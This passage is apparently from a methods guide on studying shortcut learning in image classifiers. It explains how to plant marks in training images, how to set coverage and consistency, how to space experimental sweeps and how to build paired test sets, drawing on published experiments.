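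If each class has its own mark, every training picture can have one. The label can then be predicted from which mark appears, but not from the mere presence of a mark. The experimenter can push a test picture towards any class, but the marks have to be equally easy to learn. For example, a handwritten 1 covers fewer pixels than an 8, so the class with the 1 may seem more robust than it is. With many classes, the marks also become similar. Evtimov and colleagues needed up to three digits for ImageNet, where the Pembroke corgi is number 263 and its neighbours in the list differ from it by a single digit. Training a second model with the marks assigned to different classes helps separate the effect of a mark from that of its class.

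### Marks that a model already knows

Developers often start with a pretrained network, one already trained on a large collection of images. Such a network may react to a mark for reasons unrelated to the experiment. For example, *Mark My Words* (2023) warns that networks trained on ImageNet may contain detectors for the Chinese watermarks on its "carton" pictures.

Readable text is the clearest case. *SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) trained small classifiers on top of three frozen pretrained networks to sort pictures into ten ImageNet classes. OpenAI's CLIP and Google's SigLIP had learned from pictures paired with text, and Meta's DINOv2 from pictures alone. In training, the researchers stamped pictures with the name of their own class in transparent letters, and in testing they used the name of another class. These are the losses in accuracy compared with clean pictures,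 in percentage points.

| Picture and stamp | CLIP | SigLIP | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat with the word "husky" | 42 | 16 | 0 |
| Goldfish with the word "church" | 24 | 12 | 0 |

Each class had 50 test pictures, so CLIP's 42-point loss corresponds to 21 cat pictures. Zaigrajew and colleagues suggest that DINOv2 was immune because it had never learned to use written hints. That is plausible but untested, since the three networks differ in other ways too. The researchers picked the pairs that did the most damage, so other words probably affect CLIP less.

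The small classifiers had seen the correct class names in training, so their errors may come from what "husky" already meant to CLIP or from what the classifiers learned about the stamps. A control classifier trained without stamps would separate the two. If it also moves from "cat" to "husky", the effect comes from what the word already meant to CLIP.

An abstract symbol usually avoids this problem because the model learns its link to a label from the marked training images. Symbols are therefore better for comparing how readily different models learn a shortcut, since a comparison using class names would also depend on how well each model reads. Text is the right choice for questions about text, such as whether a model trained on captions will be misled by writing on a product. Words that don't name any class, like the copyright terms in *MiMu*, lie between the two.

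### Faults in stamping

Training programs usually crop, flip and resize images before passing them to the network, so a mark that looks right in the stamped file can be changed or missing in the network's input.

| Fault | How it shows |
|---|---|
| The mark covers core content | The clean-trained control scores lower on marked pictures than on clean ones, with errors spread over several classes |
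| Random crops cut the mark off | Some pictures have only part of a mark, or none, when they reach the network |
| Flips mirror the mark | Letters run backwards, and marks appear on the wrong side |
| Compression or resizing erases the mark | The mark is clear in the file but faint or missing in the network's input |
| The stamping code leaves a second trace | A network can tell processed pictures from untouched ones even when the code adds no visible mark |

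Random cropping can remove the mark from most training pictures. Suppose the pictures are 256 pixels square, the mark fills a 20-pixel square in the upper left corner, and the training program cuts out a random piece of 224 × 224 pixels. The piece can start at 33 positions in each direction, and some of the mark survives only if it starts at one of the first 20 in both, which has a probability of (20/33)², or about 37%. A planned coverage of 90% would therefore fall to about 33%, and most of the surviving marks would be incomplete. For testing, programs often use the central piece instead, which would contain only a 4 × 4 pixel corner of the mark, so the model would appear very robust.

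Flipping the pictures is often harmless. Of the letters that Palepu and Beam used, only A looks the same in a mirror, but a network can learn both versions of a P. Flips cause problems when one class is marked with a "b" and another with a "d", or when the same mark sits on the left for one class and on the right for the other. If the program flips half the pictures at random, the side no longer predicts the label.

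Resizing fades thin lines the most. Shrinking a picture from 1,000 to 250 pixels across by averaging reduces a white line one pixel wide on a black background to a quarter of full brightness, or an eighth at α = 0.5. It isn't always obvious which marks will survive. Evtimov and colleagues found that aggressive random changes to the training pictures undid their faint brightness pattern but not their scattered bright pixels. They recommended a stronger brightness pattern, which is also easier to see.

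The second trace is the hardest to notice. Suppose the code opens the selected pictures, stamps them and saves them as JPEGs again, but leaves the other pictures alone. The marked pictures then have traces of an extra round of compression over their whole area, and a network can learn those instead of the mark. Zech and colleagues' network could identify the hospital from most regions of an X-ray, which shows that such widespread traces are a realistic danger. Sending every picture through the same code, with α = 0 for those that should stay unmarked, prevents this. For those pictures the formula gives x' = x, so any difference from the original file comes from the processing.

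### Checks before the main experiment

1. Choose a mark that doesn't already occur in the collection, and keep it off the core feature.
2. Look at a few dozen pictures exactly as they reach the network, after all cropping, flipping and resizing. Count how many still have a complete mark.
3. Score the clean-trained control on marked and clean copies of the same pictures. If its answers move towards the class that the mark will stand for, the mark already has a meaning.
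4. Test whether a model can detect the mark at all. Put it on a random half of the pictures in every class, and train a network of the same kind to report whether each picture has one. If there are several marks, train it to report which one. It should be right almost every time on new pictures. With a single mark, a score near 50% means that the main experiment can't work. A high score means only that the network can find the mark, not that it will use it in place of the content.
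5. Repeat the detection test with α = 0. This time a score near 50% is the right result, and anything clearly above it points to a second trace.
6. After a pilot run of the real training, show the model pictures that contain the mark but no core content, as Dembinsky and colleagues did with their three cues. If it names the associated class more often than chance, it has learned the link between mark and label.

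## Setting how well the mark predicts the label

Once the mark works, the experimenter has to decide how many training images to mark and how often the mark should agree with the label. Papers often combine both decisions in one number, such as "95% correlation", but the two affect a network differently.

### Coverage and consistency

Coverage, c, is the share of training images that the experimenter picks for marking. Consistency, q, is the share of the picked images that the experimenter treats according to their label. If every class has its own mark, c is the share of images with a mark, and q is the share of those images whose mark matches their label.

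A single mark tied to the positive label, like each letter in Palepu and Beam's X-rays, is slightly different. Here agreement means stamping a positive image or leaving a negative one blank, and disagreement means the reverse. A positive image therefore has the mark if the experimenter picks it and treats it correctly, and a negative image has the mark if the experimenter picks it and treats it incorrectly:

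P(mark | positive) = cq

P(mark | negative) = c(1 − q)

These two probabilities determine how well a model could do if it used only the mark. The mark ranks a pair correctly if only the positive image has it, ranks it wrongly if only the negative image has it, and otherwise leaves a tie. The AUC of the mark alone is therefore half of one plus the difference between the two probabilities:

AUC = (1 + c(2q − 1)) / 2

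Palepu and Beam set both c and q to 0.9. A positive image therefore had the letter with probability 0.81 and a negative image had it with probability 0.09, so the AUC of the letter alone was (1 + 0.72)/2 = 0.86. If half the images are positive, a model that labels images by the mark alone is also right 86% of the time, and the correlation between mark and label is c(2q − 1)/√(c(2 − c)), or about 0.72. So "90%", "0.86" and "0.72" can all describe the same training set, and a paper that reports only one of them should specify which measure it is.

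### When positive images are rare

The AUC of 0.86 doesn't depend on how common the positive label is, but the meaning of a single mark does. If π is the share of positive images, then

P(positive | mark) = πq / (πq + (1 − π)(1 − q))

Coverage cancels out of the probability that a marked image is positive. With balanced classes, π is 0.5 and this probability equals q, so under the 0.9 and 0.9 rule, 90% of marked images are positive.

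Now suppose that only 100 of 1,000 images are positive. The same rule marks 81 of the 100 positive images and 81 of the 900 negative ones, so a marked image is positive only half the time. A model that labels by the mark alone gets 81 positive and 819 negative images right, or 900 in all, which is no better than labelling every image negative. But the mark still raises the probability of a positive label from 10% to 50%, and its absence lowers that probability to about 2%. A network can therefore reduce its training loss by using the mark, even though this wouldn't improve its accuracy.

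In an experiment with several labels, the same rule can therefore produce some marks that are more reliable than others. In the X-ray test set, 34% of the images showed atelectasis and 14% showed consolidation. If the training images had the same proportions, 82% of the images stamped with the letter for atelectasis would show atelectasis, but only 60% of those stamped with the letter for consolidation would show consolidation. An experimenter who wants equally reliable marks can directly choose how many positive and negative images to stamp for each label, for example 81 positive and 9 negative.

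### Few marks that are always right

Suppose c = 0.3 and q = 1, so the mark is on 30% of the positive images and none of the negative ones. With balanced classes, a model that labels by the mark alone is right on 65% of the images, because it correctly labels all the negatives and 30% of the positives.

Setting c = 1 and q = 0.65 also gives 65%, but a network that follows the mark is then wrong on 35% of the training images. At c = 0.3 and q = 1, a network that answers "positive" whenever it detects the mark is right on every marked image and needs the core feature only for the rest. The copyright tag in PASCAL VOC was closer to this case of few but reliable marks, since it appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures.

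| c | q | P(mark given positive) | P(mark given negative) | AUC of mark alone | Marked image is positive (half positive) | Marked image is positive (a tenth positive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.65 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 65% | 17% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.86 | 90% | 50% |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 95% | 68% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100% | 100% |

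For a published design, c is the sum of the two probabilities, and q is the probability for positive images divided by c. For example, *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) used handwritten digits with a 3 × 3 pixel patch in the corner. The patch was on 95% of the digits from 0 to 4 and on 5% of those from 5 to 9, so c = 1 and q = 0.95. Only about half the pictures have a patch, but c is 1 because a missing patch is also a cue in this design.

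### A mark that is never wrong and never missing

When c and q are both 1, "follow the mark" and "follow the content" fit every training image equally well. If a network then follows the mark on an adversarial test set, it is showing a preference between two rules that the training data couldn't separate, rather than making a mistake.

In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) trained a network to separate sheep from cows and put a red square on the training pictures of sheep. The network then frequently labelled sheep without a square as cows. In training, the rule "no square means cow" was as accurate as any rule about the animals. Such an experiment cannot measure over-reliance, which is reliance beyond what the mark's predictive value justifies, because a mark that predicts the label perfectly justifies complete reliance.

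Perfect correlation is still useful for studying which features a network prefers. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, made pictures of ten shapes in ten textures and ten colours, and trained two kinds of image network on sets where two of these features predicted the label perfectly. They then froze each network and trained a linear readout to identify the features from its internal activity. Colour was much easier to read out than shape when those two features predicted the label, and shape was easier than texture when those two did. The order was the same in untrained networks. In some layers, the less readable feature was harder to read out after training than before, although it predicted the label perfectly.

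Testing whether a network follows a mark against the evidence requires counterexamples, which are images where the mark is wrong. Palepu and Beam included them by giving 9% of their X-rays incorrect letters. A very small number may not be enough, however. Lim and colleagues note that a network can fit the exceptions in its training data almost perfectly and still do badly on new images of the same kind.

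### Raising coverage while the mark is always right

Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, tested how few marked images a network needs to learn the link between mark and label. They used CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training pictures, and two sets of 60,000 small greyscale pictures, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing. They added a pattern to between one and several thousand pictures, all from a single target class, such as aeroplanes. Some patterns were small shapes, and others were noise that covered the whole picture.

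To measure the effect, they defined a spurious score. Let p(x) be the probability that the network gives to the target class for a test picture x, and let x′ be the same picture with the pattern added. The score is the share of test pictures for which

p(x′) − p(x) > ε

They set ε to one divided by the number of classes, which is 0.1 for ten classes. With the strongest noise pattern, the score was significantly higher with three marked training pictures than with none, on all three datasets and for both target classes they report. When three of 5,000 aeroplanes are marked, the mark alone has an AUC of 0.5003, so it was almost useless for predicting labels across the whole training set. But every marked picture was an aeroplane, and that seems to have been enough to raise the score.

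The spurious score is very sensitive. A rise in the target class's probability from 0.02 to 0.15 counts, although the network's answer probably stays the same. A picture already above 0.9 can't count, so the score will rarely go far above 0.9 when a tenth of the test pictures belong to the target class. Like any score in these tests, it needs a clean-trained control for comparison.

Yang and colleagues also put the pattern on every test picture outside the target class and measured accuracy. Even networks trained without marked pictures lost some accuracy, especially with the strongest noise, which suggests that the pattern hid part of the content. Training on marked pictures lowered accuracy further once there were about 10 to 100 of them, or roughly 0.02% to 0.2% of the training set. Accuracy on clean pictures hardly changed. For CIFAR-10, it stayed between 87.6% and 89.3% across all the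 networks.

The effect also occurs without synthetic patterns. In a further experiment, they removed the pictures in one setting, such as "autumn", from a photo collection, then put back a few of one class. In five of nine trials, ten such pictures were enough to make a pretrained network mislabel significantly more pictures of other things in that setting as that class.

Bacha and George trained small networks from scratch on dogs, ships and cars from CIFAR-10, with a coloured square on a share of the dogs. They trained one at each of 17 shares from 0% to 100%, and tested it on ships with the square and dogs without it. As the share grew, the networks soon began to label ships with the square as dogs, but they still recognised most dogs without it until the share was very high.

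Arithmetic can explain the difference. If s is the share of dogs with a square, every training picture with a square shows a dog, however small s is. The absence of a square is much weaker evidence. With three equally large classes, the share of dogs among pictures without a square is

(1 − s) / (3 − s)

This is 33% when s = 0 and 20% when s = 0.5, but only 2.4% when s = 0.95. Even then, if all 5,000 training dogs in CIFAR-10 are used, 250 have no square, and the network can learn about dogs from them.

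The threshold seems to be much higher in a sweep by Hinns and Martens. They stamped watermarks on a growing share of zebra pictures and on no horse pictures, and trained a network for each share. The watermarks had varying text and appeared in a random corner. They then measured accuracy on a clean test set and on one with watermarks. Both accuracies stayed fairly stable until more than 25% of the zebras had a watermark, although heatmaps highlighted the watermarks from about 15%. Above 25%, the difference between the two accuracies grew from 3.6 to 50 percentage points, at which point the network relied entirely on the watermark.

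The measure probably causes much of the delay. The watermark agreed with the label in this test set, so it could only correct errors the network made on clean pictures. A network that is right on 96% of the clean pictures can gain at most four points, however much it relies on the watermark. The difference becomes large only when the network starts to misclassify zebras without a watermark, much as dogs without a square became hard to recognise only at extreme shares. Testing on horses with a watermark would probably have revealed the shortcut earlier.

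### Raising consistency while the mark is always informative

Other researchers keep c at 1 and vary q, so every image carries a cue but some of the cues are wrong. Hermann and Lampinen used lists of 32 zeros and ones instead of pictures. Half of each list contained an easy feature, which a single linear layer could extract. The other half contained a hard feature, which required a nonlinear combination of several digits. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, and the researchers varied how often the easy feature matched it, between 50% and 100%. They trained a five-layer network on 256 examples and measured its use of each feature on test data where the other feature was random.

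When the easy feature was a poor predictor, the network used the hard one. But when the easy feature predicted the label correctly 80% of the time, the network already relied more on it, even though the hard feature was right more often and an ideal classifier would have followed the hard feature whenever the two disagreed. At that level, the hard feature was also difficult to read out from the network's internal activity, so the network had largely failed to learn it.

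This roughly fits the rule that Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues later derived for a simplified network, in which availability and predictivity multiply. Under that rule, a shortcut that is right 80% of the time outweighs a core feature that is right 90% of the time once the shortcut is about one and a half times as available.

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, also used lists, of +1s and −1s, and measured how long a network took to learn the core feature. In one set of experiments, the core feature was the product of ten entries and always gave the label. The shortcut was the product of fewer entries, which made it easier to learn. The confounder strength λ was the share of examples in which the two agreed, so it corresponds to q when c = 1. The network received new examples throughout training. The time it took to learn the core feature hardly changed as λ rose to about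 0.8, then increased considerably.

Their theory explains why the slowdown starts late. Suppose the network has already learned the shortcut and gives probability λ to the label that it indicates. On the share λ of examples where the shortcut is right, the remaining error is 1 − λ. On the share 1 − λ where it is wrong, the error is λ. Both kinds of error push the network towards the core feature, with a combined strength of 2λ(1 − λ). When λ = 0.5 and the shortcut is useless, this is 0.5. Relative to that case, the push is

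4λ(1 − λ)

| Confounder strength λ | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push towards the core feature | 1 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0 |

The curve is almost flat at first and steep near the end, with no sudden break at 0.8. At λ = 1 the push disappears, because a network that relies fully on a perfect shortcut makes no errors to learn from. The formula assumes that separate parts of the network handle the two features and that the core part has learned almost nothing yet, so it describes one stage of training rather than the final result. Qiu and colleagues also suggest that the shortcut is harder to unlearn when λ is high.

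With unlimited new examples, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly, even at λ = 0.99. With a fixed training set, high values of λ significantly reduced its final performance. Real image collections are fixed, so most developers can't rely on the recovery seen with unlimited examples.

They also trained image networks on pairs of pictures, with a vehicle as the core feature and a handwritten digit as the shortcut. Networks pretrained on ImageNet relied little on the digit even at high values of λ, while networks trained from scratch relied on it more. A threshold measured on one kind of network may therefore not apply to the other.

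Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared three tasks in which a feature unrelated to the task matched the label in 95% of the training images. In one task, the network had to detect drusen, small deposits under the retina, and the researchers planted a mark by filtering a narrow band of fine detail out of eye scans. In the other two, the feature was already in the images. The table gives the AUC of ordinary networks on a decorrelated test set and on an inverted one, where 95% of the images had the combinations of feature and label that were rare in training.

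| Task | Unrelated feature | Decorrelated | Inverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0–4 or 5–9 | thickness of the strokes | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Fluid around the lungs | sex of the patient | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Drusen in eye scans | planted filter | 0.92 | 0.74 |

The fall ranged from 0.07 to 0.33, so the 95% figure alone is a poor guide to how far a network will rely on a mark. The result on eye scans was also unstable, with a standard deviation of 0.15 in the AUC on the inverted set across five trainings.

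For the digits, they then varied the strength and compared ordinary networks with networks trained by methods meant to reduce shortcut use. At strengths up to 85%, the methods hardly helped on the inverted test set. At 95%, most of them raised the AUC by about 0.05 to 0.10, and at 98% the best raised it by 0.25 to 0.30. An experimenter who tested only at 85% could have concluded that the methods were useless.

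### Why the thresholds differ

| Sweep | What varied | What the researchers measured | Where the effect appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | coverage, q = 1 | probability of the target class | 1 to 3 images |
| Yang and colleagues | coverage, q = 1 | accuracy on other classes with the pattern | about 10 to 100 images |
| Bacha and George | coverage, q = 1 | accuracy on ships with a square | low shares of dogs |
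| Bacha and George | coverage, q = 1 | accuracy on dogs without a square | extreme shares of dogs |
| Hinns and Martens | coverage, q = 1 | difference between clean and watermarked accuracy | above 25% of zebras |
| Hermann and Lampinen | consistency, c = 1 | which feature the answers followed | by 80% |
| Qiu and colleagues | consistency, c = 1 | time to learn the core feature | about 80% |
| Müller and Berens | consistency, c = 1 | benefit of methods against shortcuts | above 85% |

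These results are consistent with one another. The lowest thresholds come from marks that never appeared with the wrong label, so the training set contained no counterexamples to the shortcut. When every image has a cue and some cues are wrong, the wrong cues reduce reliance on the shortcut, and the effect tends to appear only once they are rare.

The choice of measure matters almost as much, because a network's probabilities change before its answers do. Its answers also change on images with a misleading mark before they change on clean images.

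The mark itself also matters. Lim and colleagues analysed a linear network, one without nonlinear units, trained on images that fall into clusters, such as the marked images of one class. Let π be the share of images in a cluster, m the distance of its centre from the origin, and V the average variance within clusters. If the centres lie at right angles to one another, their formula implies that the output at the centre of a cluster reaches this fraction of the correct value:

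πm² / (V + πm²)

The fraction reaches one half when π = V/m². To reach that point, a cluster must make up a tenth of the training set if its images vary a lot, so that V/m² is 0.1, but only a thousandth if V/m² is 0.001. Yang and colleagues found something similar in their linear model, where even a tiny share of marked examples had a sharp effect if the pattern was strong compared with the surrounding noise. Real networks aren't linear, but this may partly explain why an identical noise pattern had a detectable effect after three images, while watermarks with varying words and positions needed more images to have a visible effect.

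### Spacing the sweep

An experimenter should therefore train at several strengths and report the whole curve. For consistency, each step should cut the share of counterexamples by a similar factor. Equal steps in percentage points work poorly because going from 50% to 60% removes only a fifth of the counterexamples, while going from 89% to 99% removes most of them. For coverage, the number of marked images should likewise change by a similar factor at each step.

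| Sweep | Held fixed | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | c = 0.9 | q = 0.5, 0.75, 0.9, 0.97, 0.99, 1 |
| Coverage | q = 1 | c = 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3, 0.9 |

The two sweeps share the setting c = 0.9, q = 1, so there are 12 settings in all. At c = 0, the network is the clean-trained control. At q = 0.5, the network is trained on many marks that carry no information about the label, so any difference between its scores and the control's comes from the presence of marks in training, not from their link with the label. The shared setting is close to perfect correlation, so the experimenter should treat a strong effect there mainly as a preference.

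Some practical points make the curve easier to trust.

1. Count the images as well as the percentages. With 10,000 training images, c = 0.9 and q = 0.99 leave 90 counterexamples, but with 1,000 images they leave only 9, which a network could simply memorise.
2. Fix the number of wrong marks instead of drawing it at random. If 100 images are due for marking at q = 0.95, a random draw could easily produce three wrong marks in one run and eight in another.
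3. Mark the images in a fixed random order, so that those with a mark at c = 0.1 also have it at c = 0.3. The difference between two points then doesn't depend on which images happened to get marks.
4. Train at least three networks per setting, with different random starting values. For the table above, that means 36 trainings. The spread that Müller and Berens found on eye scans shows how misleading a single run can be.
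5. If that is too expensive, start with c = 0.9 and q = 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99, plus one setting with c = 0.1 and q = 1. Then add points where the scores change most.

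## Building the paired test sets

After training, the experimenter needs pairs of test images that differ only in the mark. This is easy with a planted mark because the unmarked original of every image still exists. With a natural shortcut, someone has to edit the cue out of the picture. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, discarded pairs if the removal failed, changed other content or left obvious traces of editing.

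### Four copies of each image

1. Divide the images into training, validation and test sets before stamping anything.
2. Choose the position, size and opacity of the mark once for each test image, and use the same values in every marked copy.
3. Make the clean copy with the same program at α = 0, so that all four copies go through the same processing.
4. Record the image's identifier, label and mark with each copy.

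Suppose two classes are equally common and each has its own mark. The table gives the accuracy of three hypothetical networks. One uses only the image content and is right 90% of the time, one always predicts the class that the mark belongs to, and one always predicts the other class.

| Copy | Mark on each image | Uses content | Follows mark | Reverses mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | none | 90% | unknown | unknown |
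| Shortcut | its own class's | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Adversarial | the other class's | 90% | 0% | 100% |
| Decorrelated | either, at random | 90% | 50% | 50% |

The clean copy has no marks, so it shows how well a network can classify the images from their content. The shortcut copy is close to what a developer would get by holding back some of the marked training data, and a network can score high on it by using either the mark or the content. In the adversarial copy, the mark and the content disagree on every image, so the network's predictions show which one it follows. In the decorrelated copy, the mark carries no information about the label, so a network can't gain by following it or by reversing it.

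The adversarial test set follows a fixed rule that depends only on the labels, so the experimenter can make it before training any networks and use it to test all of them. This differs from the usual meaning of "adversarial example" in machine learning, which is an image with a tiny change that an attacker has computed from a particular network to change its prediction.

Searching for the most damaging cue gives yet another measure. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) tried many backgrounds behind each object from ImageNet-9. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the network name the background's class. This rate is a worst case, so it isn't comparable with an average over an inverted test set.

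The same experiments show why all copies need the same processing. Xiao and colleagues cut objects out of photographs and pasted them onto other backgrounds. A ResNet-50 they trained on photographs from the same nine classes scored 96.3% on the original test photographs, 89.9% when the new background came from another picture of the same class, and 75.6% when it came from a random class. Of the 20.7 percentage points lost with random-class backgrounds, 6.4 were lost even when the background matched the class, probably because of the cutting and pasting. A researcher who compared only the originals with the random-class copies would have attributed the whole loss to misleading backgrounds.

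### Forty-five pairs of classes

In *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*, Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021) used three of the four copies. They trained networks to separate the two classes in each of the 45 possible pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, such as aeroplanes and ships. Each class had 4,500 training pictures and 500 validation pictures.

The first type of mark tested was a horizontal line of three pixels in the upper left corner, red for one class and blue for the other. The second was a faint noise pattern over the whole picture, different for each class. A random 30% of the training and validation pictures in each class carried a mark, always the correct one for that class, so c = 0.3 and q = 1. A classifier that used only the mark would have an accuracy of 65%.

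Dagaev and colleagues made three versions of the CIFAR-10 test pictures. In the "congruent" (shortcut) set, every picture has its own class's mark. In the "incongruent" (adversarial) set, every picture has the other class's mark. The "neutral" (clean) set contains the original pictures. They averaged results over ten training runs for each pair of classes.

Ordinary training produced very high accuracy on the congruent sets and low accuracy on the incongruent ones, with both marks and both large networks tested, a ResNet-56 and a VGG-11. This result is fairly easy to interpret because 70% of the training pictures had no mark, so the networks were familiar with neutral pictures, and every mark in the incongruent set had also appeared in training. Only the combination of mark and content was new. But training included no counterexamples, so the result shows a preference for the mark and not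 over-reliance on it.

They also trained a tiny network, with a single convolutional layer of four channels, to see whether it would pick up the marks and little else. A simple classifier using this network's confidence in the correct label could tell marked training pictures from unmarked ones 91.53% of the time for the line and 90.4% for the noise. With the large network's confidence, the figures were 70.02% and 70.01%, about the accuracy of calling every picture unmarked, since 70% had no mark. The large network fitted marked and unmarked pictures alike, so its confidence in its training labels did not reveal the shortcut.

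In another experiment, Dagaev and colleagues trained a ResNet-56 on handwritten digits whose colour correlated with the digit. Its accuracy was 0.999 on new coloured digits and 0.384 on digits without the colour. The 0.384 is an average over ten runs with a standard deviation of 0.128, so accuracy varied a lot between networks.

The fall in accuracy from 0.999 to 0.384 shows that the network relied on colour, but not that colour would override shape when the two conflict. Testing that would take an adversarial copy, for example one with every 3 in the colour of the 7s. Some of the fall may also come from the unfamiliar look of ordinary digits, because the network had trained only on coloured ones. Still, 0.384 is well above the roughly 0.1 expected from guessing among ten digits, so the network had learned something about shape.

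### When a missing mark is a clue

The lines in the CIFAR-10 experiment are two-sided marks, because each class has its own. A one-sided mark goes with one class only, and its absence points to the other class. The size of this effect depends on how often each class is unmarked in training. The odds that an image is positive change by this factor when it has no mark:

[1 − P(mark | positive)] / [1 − P(mark | negative)]

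Each letter in Palepu and Beam's X-rays was missing from 19% of positive images and 91% of negative ones, so its absence multiplied the odds that an image was positive by 0.19/0.91, or about 0.21. With two-sided marks and equal coverage c in both classes, the factor is (1 − c)/(1 − c) = 1, so a missing mark doesn't change the odds.

Marking only one class can also make a test set's description ambiguous. Hinns and Martens, who marked only zebras in training, call one of their test sets "fully watermarked". If their network relied entirely on the watermark, it would score as follows on five kinds of test set.

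| Test set | Zebras | Horses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | no mark | no mark | 50% |
| Shortcut | mark | no mark | 100% |
| Adversarial | no mark | mark | 0% |
| Every picture marked | mark | mark | 50% |
| Decorrelated | half marked | half marked | 50% |

The network scored 100% on the watermarked set, which is possible only if the horses in it had no watermark. The table shows that a score of 50% can come from three different test sets, each with its own pattern of errors. On the clean set the network misclassifies all the zebras, and if every picture has a mark it misclassifies all the horses. Papers that use a one-sided mark should therefore say which classes carry it in each test set and give the accuracy for each class.

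The share of marked images also affects scores on a decorrelated test set. In *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026), Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues marked every handwritten 6 in training. For their decorrelated test set, they put the same mark on 20% of the images, drawn evenly from all ten digits. Suppose a network labels every marked image "6", never gives that label to an unmarked one, and makes no other mistakes. It mislabels the marked images of other digits (18% of the test set) and the unmarked 6s (8%), so its accuracy is still 74%. If half the images were marked, the same network would score 50%.

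Two-sided marks don't guarantee a neutral clean set either. In *Hiding a plane with a pixel*, Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2020) marked every training picture in all ten CIFAR-10 classes. Each class had its own density of black and white specks, its own average brightness of uniform noise, or its own colour and approximate position for a single pixel. The networks were nearly perfect when the test pictures had the right mark, but accuracy was at or below the 10% expected from guessing when they had another class's specks or pixel. Accuracy below 10% means the networks were systematically choosing a wrong class, as they would if they followed the mark.

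Without any mark, accuracy was mostly close to chance. With uniform noise, removing the mark lowered accuracy more than replacing it with another class's mark. Malhotra and colleagues suggest that the network relied on some noise being present. Every training image had noise, so a clean one was unlike anything in the training set. The best way to make the clean set neutral is therefore to use a different mark for each class, with the same coverage in every class, and to leave a good number of training images unmarked.

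### One letter in the test, several in training

Besides reversing the association, Palepu and Beam's X-ray test sets differ from their training images in the number of letters per image. Training images could have several letters at once, but a test image had at most one, the letter for the finding under test.

The network could have learned something from the number of letters. An image with all five letters showed either a patient with all five findings and correct marks or a patient with none of them and incorrect marks. At least a third of the examinations had no findings, and 9% of those images would get incorrect marks, so about 3% of all training images had five letters and none of the findings. Patients with all five findings would have to make up about 3.7% of the collection to produce as many five-letter images, which seems unlikely. An image with five letters therefore probably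 showed a patient with none of the findings more often than a patient with all of them.

An A on its own was a much more reliable sign of atelectasis. It appeared by mistake only on patients who had the other four findings but not atelectasis, and those patients are presumably rare. The test images therefore probably showed each letter in its most reliable form, which may have made the network's reliance look stronger than it would be on images with several letters. The clean-trained control can't correct for this, because the difference comes from what the other network had learned.

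To build a better test set, the experimenter would first give each test image every letter it should have under the training rule, then add or remove only the letter under test. For a patient with an enlarged heart (C) and excess fluid in the lungs (E), the copies would look like this:

| Copy | Letters in the original test | Letters with one changed at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut, for enlarged heart | C | C, E |
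| Adversarial, for enlarged heart | none | E |
| Shortcut, for atelectasis | none | C, E |
| Adversarial, for atelectasis | A | A, C, E |

The E may still give the network information about the heart, since the two findings often occur together, but it is the same in both copies and can't cause a difference between them. Wang and Lu used the UrbanCars benchmark in a similar way. Its pictures have two independent shortcuts, the background scene and an accompanying object, and researchers can change one without changing the other.

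It would also help to change the training rule and decide separately for each letter whether it should be correct. The number of letters would then be a much weaker sign of whether to trust them.

### Which wrong mark to use

With two classes, there is only one wrong mark for each image. With four classes, there are nine ways to reassign the marks so that each class gets another class's mark, and with ten there are 1,334,961. The choice affects the score, because a cat image with the mark for "dog" is probably easier to push into the wrong class than one with the mark for "ship".

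*Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) uses 152,064 computer-generated pictures of four dog breeds, with backgrounds as the shortcut. In the version labelled "hard", 97% of each breed's pictures in one part of the training data had that breed's typical background, and 87% did in another part. The remaining training pictures had a background that all breeds shared. In testing, every picture had a new background.

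| Breed | Typical background in training | Background in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Bulldog | jungle | mountain |
| Dachshund | mountain | snow |
| Labrador | snow | desert |
| Corgi | desert | jungle |

In the test pictures, each breed appears on the background that the next breed had in training. An ordinarily trained ResNet-50 scored 71.3% on these pictures, although all the training methods Lynch and colleagues compared reached 98–99% on pictures like those used in training. When an ordinarily trained network got a dachshund wrong, it most often called it a Labrador, the breed that had snow in training. The team chose the easy version in early experiments and found the medium and hard ones in a random search of 20 trials, judging the combinations of breed and background by how well an ordinarily trained network did. The ResNet-50 scored 77.5% on the easy version, so changing only the combinations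 used in training and testing moved its score by about six points.

Their medium version shows a mistake that is easy to make. Corgis had a jungle background in training and snow in testing, but no breed had snow in training, so snow doesn't point to any wrong breed. For corgis, this tests how well the network handles an unfamiliar background rather than a reversed association.

Other versions reversed associations between groups of breeds. In training, bulldogs and dachshunds shared two backgrounds, and Labradors and corgis shared another two. The background therefore narrowed the answer to two breeds, with no counterexamples in the training data. For testing, the pairs exchanged backgrounds, which can be done in only one way. The ResNet-50's accuracy still depended on the combinations used, ranging from 53.1% to 83.8% across the three group versions.

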